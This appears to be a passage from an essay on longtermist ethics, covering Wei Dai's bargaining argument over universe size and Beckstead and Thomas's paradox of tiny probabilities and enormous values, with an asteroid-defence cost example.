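Both results are odd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make a nearly ideal future easy to reach. But if value grows in proportion to the number of minds, a tiny chance of the best possible future is better than a guaranteed utopia, which is equally odd. People who think the utopia is nearly as good as a future can get have some reason to accept a limit on total value, despite its odd results.

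### Whether this universe is too small to care about

Wei Dai has asked whether even 10^58 lives might be too few for a total utilitarian to care about. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), he returns to an argument he first made in 2014. Many people are unsure which moral view is right, and one way to handle this is to imagine the views bargaining over what to do.

Suppose a person gives equal weight to the total view and to ordinary concern for people today, and doesn't yet know how large the universe is. It is equally likely to hold 10^58 lives or 10^200. A representative bargaining for the total view should give up all influence in the smaller universe in exchange for a little more in the larger one. Giving up everything in the smaller universe loses at most half of 10^58 expected lives, while improving the larger one by a tenth gains half of 10^199. A representative of people today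 also gains from this bargain. If the universe turns out to be the smaller one, the person should act as if the bargain had been made and largely ignore the 10^58 lives.

Nobody ever made the bargain, and it is unclear why a deal that people would have made should bind them after they learn the facts. If there is no limit to how large a universe could have been, the same reasoning would also remove the total view's influence in every universe, always in exchange for more influence in a larger one. A plausible rule for moral uncertainty should probably give the total view some weight in universes of ordinary size.

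Some methods for combining moral views treat the gap between extinction and the best possible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these methods have an absurd implication. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. In decisions about fixed numbers of people, anyone using such a method would then have had to give views that put no ceiling on value less than a billionth of their former weight. Like Wei Dai's bargain, this argument implies that the total view shouldn't lose influence because the universe turns out to be bigger, but it doesn't imply that the view should lose nearly all its influence in a small universe.

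Wei Dai suggests that a total utilitarian could look for value outside this universe. If our universe is a simulation inside a much richer one, future minds might find a way to affect what happens there. He grants that this may resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. He doesn't recommend acting on the idea now, and argues only for making civilisation better at philosophy so that it can later work out whether it should.

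### Tiny chances of enormous totals

Pascal's mugging raises a problem for anyone who multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives you a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, you have less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living another 10^50,000 years, so you will almost certainly die that night.

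Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any guaranteed good, however large, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is so big that the tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a very slight drop in its probability.
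- **Non-transitivity.** One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid, for which some prize is always large enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A finite number of these drops takes the probability from certainty to any tiny value. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

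In a finite universe, the devil would soon run out of larger prizes to offer. Going from 10^14 lives to 10^58 takes 44 tenfold increases, and if each lowers the probability by 0.1%, the final chance is still 96%. But the problem returns if each increase halves the probability, because the final chance is then about 6 in 100 trillion, even though every step multiplies the expected number of lives by five. Nobody can be completely certain that physics limits the number of lives to 10^58, and a reckless theory gives weight to any chance of a larger number.

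Maximising the expected number of good lives is reckless because it could justify nearly any sacrifice for even a tiny chance of a large enough future. Recklessness also conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another. If infinite value is possible, any chance of it outweighs every finite good, so a reckless person would have to pass up 10^58 lives for the smallest chance of infinite value.

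The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on value. But if the limit covers everyone who ever lives, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how many happy people lived long ago in galaxies we can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can be especially hard to believe, since another year of torture doesn't become less bad because there has already been a lot of it.

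Another option is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. This is also timid, because a serious possibility is ignored entirely once its probability drops slightly across the threshold. It also causes trouble when many people act together. If 10,000 donors each reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, together they reduce it by one in a million, but each donor's contribution falls below the threshold and counts for nothing.

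Giving up transitivity stops the devil without timidity or recklessness, but then there may be no best choice. Someone who thinks A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A could pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

Being unsure which theory is right doesn't remove the problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected value, and gives any credence at all to a reckless theory, must become reckless. That theory's enormous payoffs outweigh everything else in the average.

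How much this threatens the case for reducing extinction risk depends on how large a future the case requires. Greaves and colleagues use a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could lower the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With an expected 10^14 future people, all on Earth, this would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 per life. Governments and individuals often act on chances as small as one in two million. Ordinary decisions offer no comparable support for an argument that needs 10^58 digital lives to outweigh a probability of 10^-30. Even the asteroid case depends on another unlikely outcome, since the 10^14 comes from assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years.
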